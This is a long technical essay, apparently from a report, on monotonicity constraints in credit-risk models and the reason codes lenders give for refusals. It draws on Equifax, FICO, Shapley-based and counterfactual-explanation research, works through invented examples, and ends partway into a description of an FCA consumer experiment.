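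A program can test a single decision tree by comparing every pair of final groups. Two groups conflict if an applicant could move from one to the other by changing utilisation alone, and the group with higher utilisation has the lower estimate. A tree with 64 final groups has only 2,016 pairs. A boosted model adds up many trees, so the program has to consider combinations of groups, one from each tree, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

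Networks with ReLU units have a similar structure. Each unit is either off or on, and as long as the pattern of off and on units stays the same, the network is a linear formula with a fixed slope. Thirty units have more than a billion patterns. Tan describes two methods from 2020 that deal with this. Liu and colleagues train an ordinary network and then use mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to verify that it is monotone. These whole-number unknowns can represent whether each unit is off or on, and the solver can rule out large blocks of patterns at once. In a method called COMET, Sivaraman and colleagues alternate between training the network and using a solver to find counterexamples, which they use to repair it.

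A solver's proof that a model is monotone covers every applicant within the input ranges given to the solver, which outside testing cannot do. But the proof applies to only one fitted model, so the lender has to repeat the verification after every retraining, which isn't necessary if monotonicity is built into the model's form.

Equifax's check is stronger than outside testing but weaker than proof. For each input, McBurnett and colleagues calculate the slope of the network's output for every sampled consumer across the input's whole range, and require the sign never to change. For their car-loan model, with 56 inputs and 200,000 consumers, checking 20 points on each consumer's curve would mean 224 million calculations. The model's owner can do that, but an outsider who has to submit applications cannot. If one consumer in 1,000 had a reversed curve, the sample would contain about 200 of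 them, so the check would almost certainly find the reversal. It could still miss one that occurs only with a combination of inputs that nobody in the sample has.

The same curves clearly showed reversals in an unconstrained network. For one consumer, the predicted score rose as the total amount past due went up. McBurnett and colleagues attribute this to overlap between inputs, which can also give a logistic regression coefficient the wrong sign.

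### Tests of the data

Statisticians also test for monotonicity, but usually to find out whether outcomes in a set of records tend to rise. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, for example, compares groups in a known order, such as bands of utilisation. For each pair of groups, it counts how often a value from the higher group exceeds a value from the lower one, then adds up the counts (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026).

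A strong trend can contain a reversal. If default rates in four successive utilisation ranges were 5%, 9%, 7% and 12%, five of the six pairs of ranges would be in the right order, and a curve that never falls could account for 93% of the variance in the rates, even though the third rate is below the second. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which studies the stated preferences of language models, treats the strict ordering and the overall trend as separate questions because a language model's choices can mostly move in the right direction and still have enough small reversals to fail the strict test.

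Even a perfect test of the records would not show whether the lender's model is monotone. Tan's unconstrained networks contained reversals that were not in their training data. The invented lender's constrained model has the opposite problem, because it leaves out a reversal that appears in its borrowers' defaults.

### Language models as credit scorers

Some researchers have tried using language models to judge loans from written descriptions, without training them on loan records. Violation rates for such models are scarce, and the clearest come from *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024). Yang gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the details and actual outcomes of Lending Club loans and asked what would have happened at a different interest rate. A borrower who defaulted should still default at a higher rate, and one who repaid should still repay at a lower rate.

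GPT-3.5 broke the first rule in 14.7% of cases and the second in 0.4%. GPT-4o, a newer model at the time, broke neither in a random sample of 10,000 loans. The first rule applies only to loans that defaulted, about 12% of the total, and that had a higher alternative rate, so at most about 1,200 loans tested it. By the 3/n calculation, the upper bound on GPT-4o's violation rate for that rule is therefore about 0.25% at best. It would be about 0.03% if all 10,000 loans had tested the rule.

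The test was also fairly easy. Yang's prompt included a forecast from a statistical model that obeys both rules by design, and GPT-3.5 matched that forecast 54% of the time. A language model could therefore follow the rules by copying the forecast. A stricter test would leave the forecast and the known outcome out of the prompt.

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it approves an applicant half the time, whatever their utilisation. If the tester asks once at 20% and once at 90%, then in a quarter of pairs the model will refuse at 20% and approve at 90% by chance alone. Testers should ask each question many times and compare the averages. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a paper on how language models describe risk in words, repeats every prompt ten times with the instructions unchanged.

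For a model that reads free text, "all else fixed" has to include the wording. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model rejected a loan application full of grammatical errors and approved one with the same finances in flawless English. The model's stated reasoning for the rejection cited the credit score, which was the same in both applications. A tester can't list every combination of the other inputs, because they include every way of writing the application.

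Many audits don't test whether a model is monotone for each applicant. For example, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, checks that a language model can read credit information by testing whether its average approval rate rises with credit score. This is a reasonable check for that purpose, but the average can rise even if a higher score lowers some applicants' chances.

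AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared three small open models' explanations of each input with the models' behavior on Lending Club loans. In all three models' explanations, a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. For one of them, Google's Gemma-2-9B, the Shapley values for high ratios were positive, which points the other way. This suggests a possible reversal but doesn't prove one, since a Shapley value need not have the same sign as the effect of changing the input.

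The researchers could have checked monotonicity directly with about as many model calls. Their Shapley values took about 440 calls per loan, and tracing an individual curve with 20 points for each of the 21 inputs would have taken 420. They report an AUC of 0.67 for Gemma, the best of the three language models, against 0.73 for a LightGBM model trained on the loans. All three language models date from 2024, and current ones may behave quite differently.

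Tabular foundation models are closer to ordinary credit scoring. These networks are trained in advance on many artificial tables, and they make a prediction for a new borrower from a table of past borrowers and the new borrower's data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) benchmarks them on credit data and lists regulatory constraints among the challenges that current versions may not fully address. There seems to be no published rate of monotonicity violations for them in credit. A test result would also be short-lived, because adding new borrowers to the table can change an applicant's individual curve even though the network's weights stay the same.

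## Giving reasons for a refusal

An American lender that refuses an applicant usually sends a letter with up to four reason codes, which are phrases taken from standard lists. The list FICO (2013) published for its scores includes "Too many inquiries last 12 months", where an inquiry is a lender's request to see the applicant's credit file. Many of the phrases state a direction, for example that the proportion of balances to credit limits is too high. Others only name a factor, such as the amount past due on accounts. For some inputs the list has a phrase for each direction, so one applicant may be told they have too few bank cards and another that they have too many.

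Software chooses the phrases that explain a refusal. It calculates how much each input lowered the applicant's score, ranks the reductions and looks up the phrases for the largest ones. The choice therefore depends on how the lender defines the reduction and on whether its model is monotone.

### Points below maximum

The standard method in the industry is points below maximum. For each input, the lender works out how much higher the score would be if that input had its best possible value and nothing else changed. Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020), in *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks*, an Equifax patent, write the points lost on input i as

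lossᵢ = f(v₁, …, vᵢ*, …, vₙ) − f(v₁, …, vᵢ, …, vₙ)

Here f is the score, with higher meaning safer, vᵢ is the applicant's value, and vᵢ* is the value that gives the highest score with the other inputs held fixed. In a logistic regression, the loss on the log-odds scale is βᵢ(vᵢ* − vᵢ). The best value is the upper end of the input's range if βᵢ is positive and the lower end if it is negative.

The same holds for any monotone model. If the score never rises as utilisation rises, then f(0, z) ≥ f(u, z) for every u and every combination z of the other inputs. Zero utilisation is therefore a best value for every applicant, so the lender doesn't have to search for one. With 30 inputs, the whole list takes 31 runs of the model. Every loss is zero or more, and a phrase like "too high" always gives the right direction.

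In an unconstrained model, the best value of a feature can differ between people. The invented lender's model estimates risk, so the best value is the one that gives the lowest estimated risk. That is an unused card for someone with an ordinary file, but a card at its limit for Ana, whose file is thin.

| Invented figures for Ana | Points lost on utilisation | Points lost on her thin file |
|---|---|---|
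| Original model, using her own best utilisation (100%) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Original model, using 0% as the best for everyone | −4.5 | 2.5 |
| Model with the monotonicity constraint | 0 | 4.5 |

The negative loss in the middle row is a sign that the lender has assumed the wrong best value. Software that lists only positive losses would hide it.

An input's best value can also lie inside its range. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, a presentation of Equifax's work on British credit files, puts the lowest risk near 10% utilisation and splits utilisation into two monotone inputs. For instance, one input could measure how far a person's utilisation is above 10%, and the other how far it is below. Each input then has its best value at an endpoint and needs its own reason phrase. FICO's list has a phrase that suits the second input, "No recent revolving balances".

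According to the patent, finding each person's best values in an unconstrained network would take too much computation. This is a weak objection for refusal letters, because trying 100 values for each of 56 inputs takes 5,600 runs of the model, which a modern computer can do easily. A better reason to want endpoints is that a lender can explain them.

Even in a monotone model, the points-below-maximum method can miss the cause of a refusal. Suppose another invented model estimates the risk at 30% for anyone who has a bankruptcy or a debt in collection, and at 5% for everyone else. An applicant with both would still be at 30% if either one were removed, so the loss on each input is zero. The method therefore lists neither problem as a reason, although the lender refused the applicant because of them.

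### Measuring against someone who was approved

Points below maximum explains why an applicant didn't get the best possible score, which is a different question from why the lender refused. An invented scorecard shows how far the answers can diverge:

| Row | Maximum | Applicant | Below maximum | Average of people who just passed | Below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 100 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
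| Late payments | 80 | 35 | 45 | 70 | 35 |
| Utilisation | 70 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 10 |

The applicant loses the most points for a short credit history, but people who barely passed have histories nearly as short. Late payments set this applicant apart from them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on refusal notices, allows lenders to compare an applicant with either people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or the average of all applicants.

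Both comparisons need a separate number of points for each factor, and a model with interactions doesn't have one. Nair and colleagues therefore pick an applicant whom the lender would accept and use baseline Shapley values to divide the gap in log-odds of default between that applicant and the refused one among the inputs. They demonstrated this on 50,000 simulated card customers with ten inputs. The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 25%, and the accepted applicant has the 75th-percentile value of each input and a probability of 1.6%. For a refused applicant with a probability of 29.4%, a short credit history accounts for 59% of the gap and recent inquiries for 31%.

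This method handles the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a debt in collection, since it assigns half of the 25-point gap to each. But, like the attributions measured against all applicants, it can give as a reason an input that made no difference. If the reference is an accepted applicant who has an ordinary file and uses 20% of the limit, then under the invented lender's constraint Ana's letter would give utilisation as the second reason, accounting for 3.5 points of an 11.5-point gap.

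Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the lender. They suggest that the most favourable one for the applicant is the nearest point at which the lender would approve, but they note that a reference that varies from person to person may be hard to explain to customers. For Ana in the original model, the nearest such point is a thin file with a card at its limit. Using this reference attributes the whole half-point gap to her utilisation and removes her thin file from the list of reasons.

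A Shapley calculation always accounts for the full gap, which can make it look more authoritative than it is. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact sum doesn't show that the lender chose an appropriate reference. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the method, and asks what would justify treating the largest contributions as the principal reasons for a refusal.

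Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should be monotone in any input that lenders expect to move risk in only one direction, because a model that breaks such a basic expectation can't give reasonable explanations. On new simulated customers, their constrained network had an AUC of 0.797, against 0.787 for the unconstrained one, which had done slightly better on the training data. The test set had only 5,000 customers, and the researchers wrote the rules that generated the defaults, so this is weak evidence about real borrowers.

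Nair and colleagues also want the estimate to change smoothly. In a single tree or a scorecard with ranges, two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and the gap between their estimates does not shrink as the applicants become more alike. They say that no one could justify such a rule to an applicant. A smooth model gives similar applicants similar estimates, but any approval cutoff can still separate them. A lender with a 15% cutoff approves an applicant at 14.99% and refuses one at 15.01%.

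### When several inputs measure one thing

Credit bureaus derive thousands of inputs from the same few records, so many of them overlap. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (Turner and McBurnett, 2019), an Equifax paper, reports a simulation of how this affects a logistic regression. It used 5,000 simulated people and two nearly identical inputs, each with a true coefficient of 0.5, and was repeated five times. The fitted coefficient of one input ranged from −0.45 to 0.64, while the sum of the two stayed between 0.88 and 1.14. The regression estimated the combined effect fairly well but could not reliably divide it between the inputs.

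Even when the signs are right, overlap among the inputs distorts the ranking of reasons. If six inputs each carry part of the effect of late payment, the applicant loses only a few points on each, and an input that overlaps with no other, such as the age of the file, moves to the top of the list.

Ranking groups of inputs is one remedy. For another of Nair's simulated applicants, with a default probability of 85.8%, three measures of late payment get 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and the length of the credit history gets 27%. Treated as a single input, late payment gets 76%, which makes a much clearer letter. This is slightly less than the sum of the three separate shares. The Shapley value of a group is generally not the sum of its members' values, so the lender has to calculate it separately.

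Turner and McBurnett go further and keep inputs that have the wrong sign instead of dropping them, provided that the group as a whole moves the score in the expected direction. They say consumers who act rationally on the resulting reasons will always improve their scores. That doesn't follow, because someone who improved only the wrong-signed input would lose points even though the group's direction is right.

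### Equifax's unconstrained models

McBurnett and colleagues tested explanations taken from a substitute model and also compared a constrained network directly with an unconstrained one. Both networks used the same 56 inputs to predict serious arrears on car loans to people with weak credit records.

The unconstrained network's score rose with the total amount past due, so the points-below-maximum method would take points from a borrower with nothing past due. For one consumer, the score also rose at first as the time since her last on-schedule instalment payment grew, then fell. The method would therefore penalise a borrower for having paid too recently.

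The researchers used points below maximum to generate reason lists from both the constrained and the unconstrained network. The two networks' lists differed in content or order in 99.79% of cases. The researchers conclude that the unconstrained network produces "nonsensical" reasons.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with Shapley values. Their reference had the best value of each input, so every contribution should have been negative. This held for the constrained network. For the unconstrained one, the main reason given to one consumer was that 98% of the instalment loan was still outstanding, but this and every other input on the chart had raised the score. A consumer with only positive contributions must have scored higher than the reference, so the reference wasn't the network's best applicant. The fault lies in how they set up the explanation as well as in the network, because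 a factor that raised the score isn't a reason for refusal under any method.

The last comparison used 45,000 customers of a European lender. An unconstrained XGBoost model with 80 inputs had a Gini coefficient of 0.424 on test data, and a constrained network with 30 inputs had 0.421. (The Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus 1, so the AUCs were 0.712 and 0.7105.) A gap that small may be chance, and the constrained model needed fewer than half as many inputs, which is a good argument for using it. But the two models also differ in method and inputs, so the result doesn't show how much the constraints alone affected the Gini coefficient.

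Equifax also reports that its unconstrained networks outperform the constrained ones on the data used to build them, but fall behind within a few months of deployment. This matters to lenders because a credit model is always built on data that is at least two years old. The paper does not give the number of comparisons.

### What the 99.79% does and doesn't measure

The figure is measured against the constrained network's lists, and any difference counts, even the same four reasons in a slightly different order. If each of the four places matched independently one time in five, 99.8% of lists would differ somewhere. The paper does not compare two constrained networks trained from different starting points, which would also disagree on some lists, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from dropping the constraint.

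The two networks are different models, and each list of reasons describes the network it came from. If the unconstrained network gives a higher score for a larger amount past due, then a borrower with nothing past due did lose points for it. The reason is absurd, but it accurately describes how the network scored that person. The 99.79% shows that the networks treat people differently. Showing that the unconstrained network's reasons were false would have required changing the named inputs and finding that its score didn't respond as the reasons implied.

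A reason can therefore go wrong in two unrelated ways. It can be true but perverse, describing model behavior that looks indefensible, or sensible but false, giving a factor and direction that everyone would expect but that the model didn't apply to the applicant.

Ana uses 90% of her limit, so "you use too little of your card" sounds perverse as a reason for refusing her, although it is true of the original model. A lender could easily tell her in good faith that "your utilisation is too high", which sounds sensible but is false. If it computes points below maximum from the surrogate without an interaction, it finds that she loses 8.5 points for her thin file and 7.65 for her utilisation, and the standard phrase for a loss on utilisation is that it is too high.

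A lender that tidies up its reasons will end up giving sensible but false ones, because only the perverse ones cause trouble. A borrower with no debts past due who is given "amount past due on accounts" as a reason will complain, and an examiner who reads the letter will ask questions. Ana, told that 90% utilisation is too high, has no cause to doubt it, and neither does the lender's compliance department, so the false reason passes review.

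The lender can tidy the reasons at several points. It can assume the expected endpoint for every applicant and drop the negative losses. It can take the reasons from a better-behaved copy of the model, though Equifax's own rules forbid this by requiring the reasons to come from the model that produced the score. Or it can give a reason without a direction. US guidance allows this, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. "Utilisation" on its own would then be a true reason for Ana's refusal, but she would almost certainly misread it.

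Keeping perverse reasons visible also helps the lender's staff see where the model departs from expectations. Some of those departures are noise and others are real. The reason "No recent revolving balances" sounds perverse because it penalises people for owing nothing, but Fair Isaac found them slightly riskier than people with a small balance. Only evidence about borrowers can distinguish real effects from noise, and a lender that filters out perverse reasons never collects it.

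A monotonicity constraint resolves the conflict by changing the model instead of the letter. With the constraint, Ana loses 4.5 points for her thin file and none for her utilisation, so the lender can give her one reason that is both true and sensible. The drawback is still that the lender ignores a real pattern in how thin-file customers repay.

### Exact reasons from a monotone model

The reasons on any of these lists may not have been enough for the refusal. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a set of inputs that, when held at the applicant's values, guarantees the same decision whatever values the other inputs take. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any input from it would break the guarantee.

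Checking that a model would refuse an applicant whatever values the other inputs take can mean trying every combination of those values. If the model is monotone, two runs are enough, one with all the other inputs at their safest values and one with them all at their riskiest. Every other combination gives a score between those two, so if both runs give a refusal, every combination does.

The algorithm frees one input at a time, along with any still free from earlier steps, and compares the model's decisions at the two extremes. If the decisions agree, the input stays free. Otherwise, it goes back to the applicant's value and becomes part of the explanation.

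In an invented example, a model estimates risk as 2 + 4L + 10u + A percent, where L is the number of late payments (0 to 4), u is utilisation (0 to 1) and A is the number of recent card applications (0 to 5). The lender refuses anyone above 15%. An applicant with three late payments, 80% utilisation and two recent applications has an estimated risk of 24%.

| Input freed | Estimate at the safest values | Estimate at the riskiest values | Result |
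|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 12%, approve | 28%, refuse | Keep in the explanation |
| Utilisation | 16%, refuse | 26%, refuse | Leave free |
| Applications (utilisation still free) | 14%, approve | 29%, refuse | Keep in the explanation |

The lender explains the refusal by citing the applicant's three late payments and two card applications, which would lead to refusal at any utilisation. Since the model is monotone, the lender can make the stronger statement that it would refuse anyone with at least three late payments and at least two applications. This statement covers every possible applicant, whereas the rule-based summaries of Rudin and Shaposhnik hold for everyone in a set of records.

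The result depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the inputs. If it frees applications before utilisation, it ends with late payments and utilisation instead. Both sets are correct, and both include late payments. Counting points below the maximum gives losses of 12 for late payments, 8 for utilisation and 2 for applications, so it favours the second set. A lender could reasonably use the points to choose the order, freeing the inputs with the smallest losses first so that those with larger losses are more likely to stay.

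The method also gives a reason to the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a debt in collection. If it frees the bankruptcy first, the applicant is still refused because of the debt, so the explanation is the debt. The explanation is the bankruptcy if the debt is freed first. Here a lender should give both, and a second algorithm from the same paper can list every minimal set. In principle that can take very long, since even deciding whether a model has more than a certain number of such sets is computationally hard. In the paper's tests, the search added almost nothing to the time spent running the model.

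Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their exact method with Anchor, a tool that samples altered copies of a case and looks for a rule that almost always preserves the prediction. On 39 cases from a bankruptcy dataset, their method needed 24 runs of the model per explanation and Anchor needed 1,217. Anchor's rule had a counterexample among the possible inputs for 64% of those cases and for 19% of 69 cases from a diabetes dataset. The two methods' explanations were about equally short, averaging one or two inputs.

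The datasets are tiny, and the counterexamples include combinations of inputs that may never occur. The guarantee also covers impossible applicants, such as those whose utilisation does not match their balance and limit, so a correct explanation may include an input that is needed only to cover them.

The more serious restriction is that the model must be monotone in every input. Suppose the curve for utilisation starts at 5%, peaks at 10% in the middle of the range and ends at 9%, and the cutoff is 9.5%. Both extremes give an approval, so the algorithm would wrongly conclude that utilisation doesn't matter. Marques-Silva and colleagues leave partly monotone models to later work. A lender that constrains most of its inputs can still use the algorithm by holding the unconstrained ones at the applicant's values throughout and freeing only the others. The resulting set of inputs still guarantees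 the refusal, but it may no longer be minimal, because an unconstrained input such as age would stay in it even if it made no difference.

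## What happens when an applicant acts on the explanation

A refusal letter explains a past decision, but many applicants want to know what to do next. To them, "proportion of balances to credit limits is too high" sounds like advice to pay down a card. Even if the reason is correct and the model is monotone in utilisation, an applicant who pays down a card can end up with the same estimate or a worse one.

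### "Never hurts" is not "helps"

Under its constrained model, the invented lender can keep its promise that using less of a card never counts against anyone. But if Ana spends her savings on clearing her card, her estimate will still be 17.5% and the lender will refuse her again. The surrogate formula was worse because it wrongly predicted that she would be approved, but the lender's true promise doesn't help her get approved either.

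Even when the estimate does fall, it may not fall enough for approval. For the invented applicant with three late payments and two recent card applications, clearing the card would lower the estimate by 8 points and still not bring approval. Monotonicity guarantees that clearing the card can't raise the estimate, but the applicant wants to know whether it would lead to approval.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines an input's responsiveness score as the share of feasible changes to that input that would lead to approval. Each change includes any knock-on effects, such as getting older while building up a longer record. Ana could move her utilisation to any of 100 other whole percentages. Under the original model the lender would approve her at only one of them, 100%, so her score for utilisation is 1%. Under the constrained model it is zero.

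They then tested how often the usual lists of reasons name an input the applicant could change to get approved. They trained models on three public datasets: home-equity credit lines (5,842 people), German loans (1,000) and *Give Me Some Credit* (120,268). For each refused applicant, the researchers listed the four inputs with the largest Shapley values.

| Data and model | No change would bring approval | Changing one input could be enough | The list included such an input |
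|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 22.7% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 17.7% |
| German loans, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 0.0% |
| German loans, XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 53.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% |

All percentages are shares of refused applicants. Those not counted in the first two columns would have to change two or more inputs at once.

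On the home-equity data with logistic regression, 77.3% of the Shapley lists contained no input that could bring approval if changed by itself. The Shapley values don't cause most of these failures, because 59% of the people refused had no such input. Among the 41% who did, the list included one a little over half the time. LIME was worse, with no such input in 92.7% of its lists. Removing inputs that nobody can change, such as age, reduced the Shapley figure only to 70.3%. Logistic regression gives each of these yes-or-no inputs a single direction, so monotonicity in the inputs did not prevent the problem.

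The German result looks worse than it should because Cheon and colleagues treated only 9 of the 36 inputs as changeable. They treated the size and length of the loan as fixed, although an applicant could ask for a smaller or shorter one. But the tests also assume that every applicant can raise their income, which makes the advice look better than it is.

They propose naming only inputs that would work, which usually leaves about two reasons instead of four. Where nothing would work, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. That seems wrong for the applicant, who may most need the reason when it is something they can't change. An "even if" statement would be better. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested such statements in a loan scenario, for example telling a refused applicant that even a much smaller loan would have been refused, and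 found that people prefer them with the reason attached. Ana's letter could read, "Even if you had paid off your card, we would still have refused you, because your credit record is short."

### Inputs that move together

A statement about utilisation with everything else fixed describes a change that people often cannot make. Opening a second card lowers utilisation, but it also adds an inquiry and shortens the average age of the person's accounts.

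Take another invented lender, whose model estimates the probability of default as

12 + 10u + 2q − a percent,

where u is utilisation, q is the number of inquiries in the last year and a is the average age of the applicant's accounts in years, counted up to 10. The model is monotone in all three inputs, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. Ben owes $2,000 on his only card, which has a $4,000 limit and is six years old. His estimate is 11%. He loses 5 points on utilisation, 4 on account age and none on inquiries, so the lender correctly gives high utilisation as the main reason.

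| What Ben does (invented figures) | Utilisation | Inquiries | Average age | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 6 years | 11% |
| Pays off $400 | 40% | 0 | 6 years | 10%, approved |
| Opens a second $4,000 card | 25% | 1 | 3 years | 13.5% |
| Imaginary change to utilisation alone | 25% | 0 | 6 years | 8.5% |

Ben opens the second card and halves his utilisation. This takes 2.5 points off his estimate, but the inquiry adds 2 and the lower average account age adds 3, so his estimate rises by 2.5 points. A year later the inquiry no longer counts and his estimate is 10.5%, so the lender refuses him again. If he had done nothing, his estimate would have been 10% by then and the lender would have approved him. If his balance stays the same, the second card leaves him worse off for four and a half years.

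This result is consistent with monotonicity, which orders two files only when one is at least as good as the other on every input. Ben's new file is better on one input and worse on two. To advise him, a lender has to run the model on his file as it would look after a particular action, such as opening a card or paying off $400.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make the same point with an example about changing jobs. A counterfactual explanation might say that earning $5,000 more would have reversed the decision. An applicant who gets the money by moving to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, and may still be refused. An applicant who waits for a raise improves both income and length of employment, so a raise of less than $5,000 would be enough. If the explanation doesn't mention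 length of employment, the applicant has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that using counterfactual explanations as advice assumes that inputs are independent, which they rarely are. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) notes that inputs a person can change one at a time may be impossible to change together. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), researchers who work on causal versions of this advice conclude that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

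### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues find several other assumptions behind advice of this kind. One is that a lender can use its own data to compare changes in different inputs. To find the "smallest" change, the lender must decide, for example, how much income is equivalent to a year of employment. One lender's data might put it at $5,000 and another's at $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. Someone who needs six gruelling months to earn a raise would do better to wait six months, if longer employment would also bring approval.

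Advice that improves a credit score can also harm the applicant in other ways. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance shouldn't stay in their current job to protect a length-of-employment input. Most explanations also address only whether the loan is approved, although lenders set an interest rate too. An applicant may learn how to qualify for an expensive loan but not a cheaper one, and a lender could choose to explain whichever is more profitable.

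They also list monotonicity, giving the example of a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed five or more. People rarely hit a target exactly, so without monotonicity their score may fall on the way to it or when they overshoot.

Cheon and colleagues found cases of this in an XGBoost model with no monotonicity constraints. One applicant was using 99% of their credit limit. The model would approve them if they used less than 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so cutting utilisation to 66% would work and cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would get them approved was a drop of at least $581. Ordinary software had learned from ordinary data that earning less helps, which Barocas and colleagues had thought an actual credit model was unlikely to learn or be allowed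 to learn. A lender's reviewers might well have caught it.

A monotonicity constraint removes this problem. If the lender would approve someone at 66% utilisation, it would also approve them at any lower figure, as long as the other inputs stayed the same. The lender can then write "66% or less" instead of naming a range with a gap in it. The constraint doesn't address the exchange rate, the interest rate or the applicant's other plans, and Ben's case shows how much depends on the other inputs staying the same.

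Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that lenders state such conditions. In their example, a bank tells a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold two years later, when she has finished saving. With a complex model, either assumption may be false, and she can't tell from the advice. Their proposed card for a decision tree trained on German loans tells an applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. It adds that any larger sum also works, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a current account, and that a change in job or number of dependants might alter the result.

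They prove that a counterfactual with no surrounding region in which it stays valid is uninformative, in the formal sense used for Shapley values, and that knowing such a region makes it informative. This is a mathematical result and doesn't show how well applicants would understand the cards, but the format would have helped in both invented cases. Ben's card would read "40% or less, without opening or applying for another account". Ana's card, under the original model, would state that the advice works only if her card is at exactly its limit, and a lender printing that would notice that something was wrong.

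### Changing the record without changing the risk

A counterfactual explanation describes the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the paper that popularised the idea, says that such statements describe a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". An applicant can therefore change an input, and with it the score, without becoming any more or less likely to default.

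Suppose two of the invented lender's customers have ordinary files, and each spends half their limit every month and pays it all back. One pays after the monthly statement, so the bureau records 50% and the model estimates 9%. The other pays the day before the statement, so the bureau records 0% and the model estimates 4%. The five-point difference comes from the payment dates. Paying early may be a sign of good finances, so this is not pure manipulation, but most of the gain comes from paying before the statement instead of after it.

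If the lender publishes the direction and many people respond, the input predicts default less well. Suppose that half the ordinary files recorded at 10% now belong to people who really use 90% and pay most of it off just before the statement. If these people default at 13% and those who really use 10% default at 5%, a refitted model would estimate 9% for both groups. The estimate for people who really use 10% would rise from 5% to 9% because of what others did. The model could stay monotone in utilisation throughout, since a monotone curve can be flat.

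Telling applicants about a relation that is true of the model can encourage harmful behavior. Chen and Ye's additive model gave borrowers a better score if they left a missed payment unpaid for another month, so anyone who learned that would have a reason not to pay.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines whether advice to applicants still holds after they follow it and the lender refits its model. The paper distinguishes changing a cause of the outcome from changing a sign of it. For example, a company that screens programmers might find that good ones tend to have a master's degree or a busy record of published code. A degree teaches something, but free tools can fake the code record. Once enough people use the tools, the refitted model gives the record no weight and rejects the people who followed advice to build one up.

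The researchers simulated this in five artificial settings and one fitted to real data on college grades. Two common methods, which look for the change in prediction that takes the least effort, recommended changing the sign rather than the cause. After the model was refitted, the acceptance rate of people who had followed this advice fell by nearly 80% in the college setting. When a method recommended only changes to causes, the acceptance rate did not fall in any setting. The mechanism carries over to credit, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen there, because the researchers assumed that changing the sign always took less effort and gave each setting only one cause and one sign.

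Even advice to change a cause of being qualified can fail. In one constructed example, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. The people the model refuses have no degree, and most lack autonomy, a hidden trait that also affects whether they are qualified. If they all earn degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. When they make up a fifth of the data for the next model, the qualified share among degree holders drops to about 43%, and a model with a 50% threshold rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one before the others earned theirs.

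König and colleagues advise recommending only changes that make the applicant better qualified. This is sound, but they concede that full knowledge of the causes is rare. Utilisation is a hard case because it can be both a sign and a source of financial strain. Paying off debt with spare income probably reduces risk, while getting a higher limit for the same debt may not, even when both lower the utilisation figure in the model by the same amount.

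The lender may also change its model or cutoff for unrelated reasons, such as a recession. If Ben pays off his $400 but the invented lender has tightened its cutoff to 9.5%, his 10% will be too high. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who wrote the 2017 paper, have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour whatever has happened to the model since. That would protect Ben, but it would also oblige the lender to approve people who changed only the record, so lenders would have to choose their advice carefully and put an expiry date on it.

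Lenders often cite gaming as a reason to disclose little. Barocas and colleagues accept that outsiders could eventually reconstruct the model from more useful advice, such as several alternative routes to approval or a tool for trying out changes. Stating only the direction of a relation reveals much less, and Fair Isaac already publishes the direction for utilisation.

### What consumers understand

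The harm a misleading reason does depends on how people read it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment, run by researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five invented credit decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for being right.

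The researchers randomly gave people one of four explanations. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but nothing about which inputs mattered. A second group saw only the inputs the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw the combination plus the exact decision rule.

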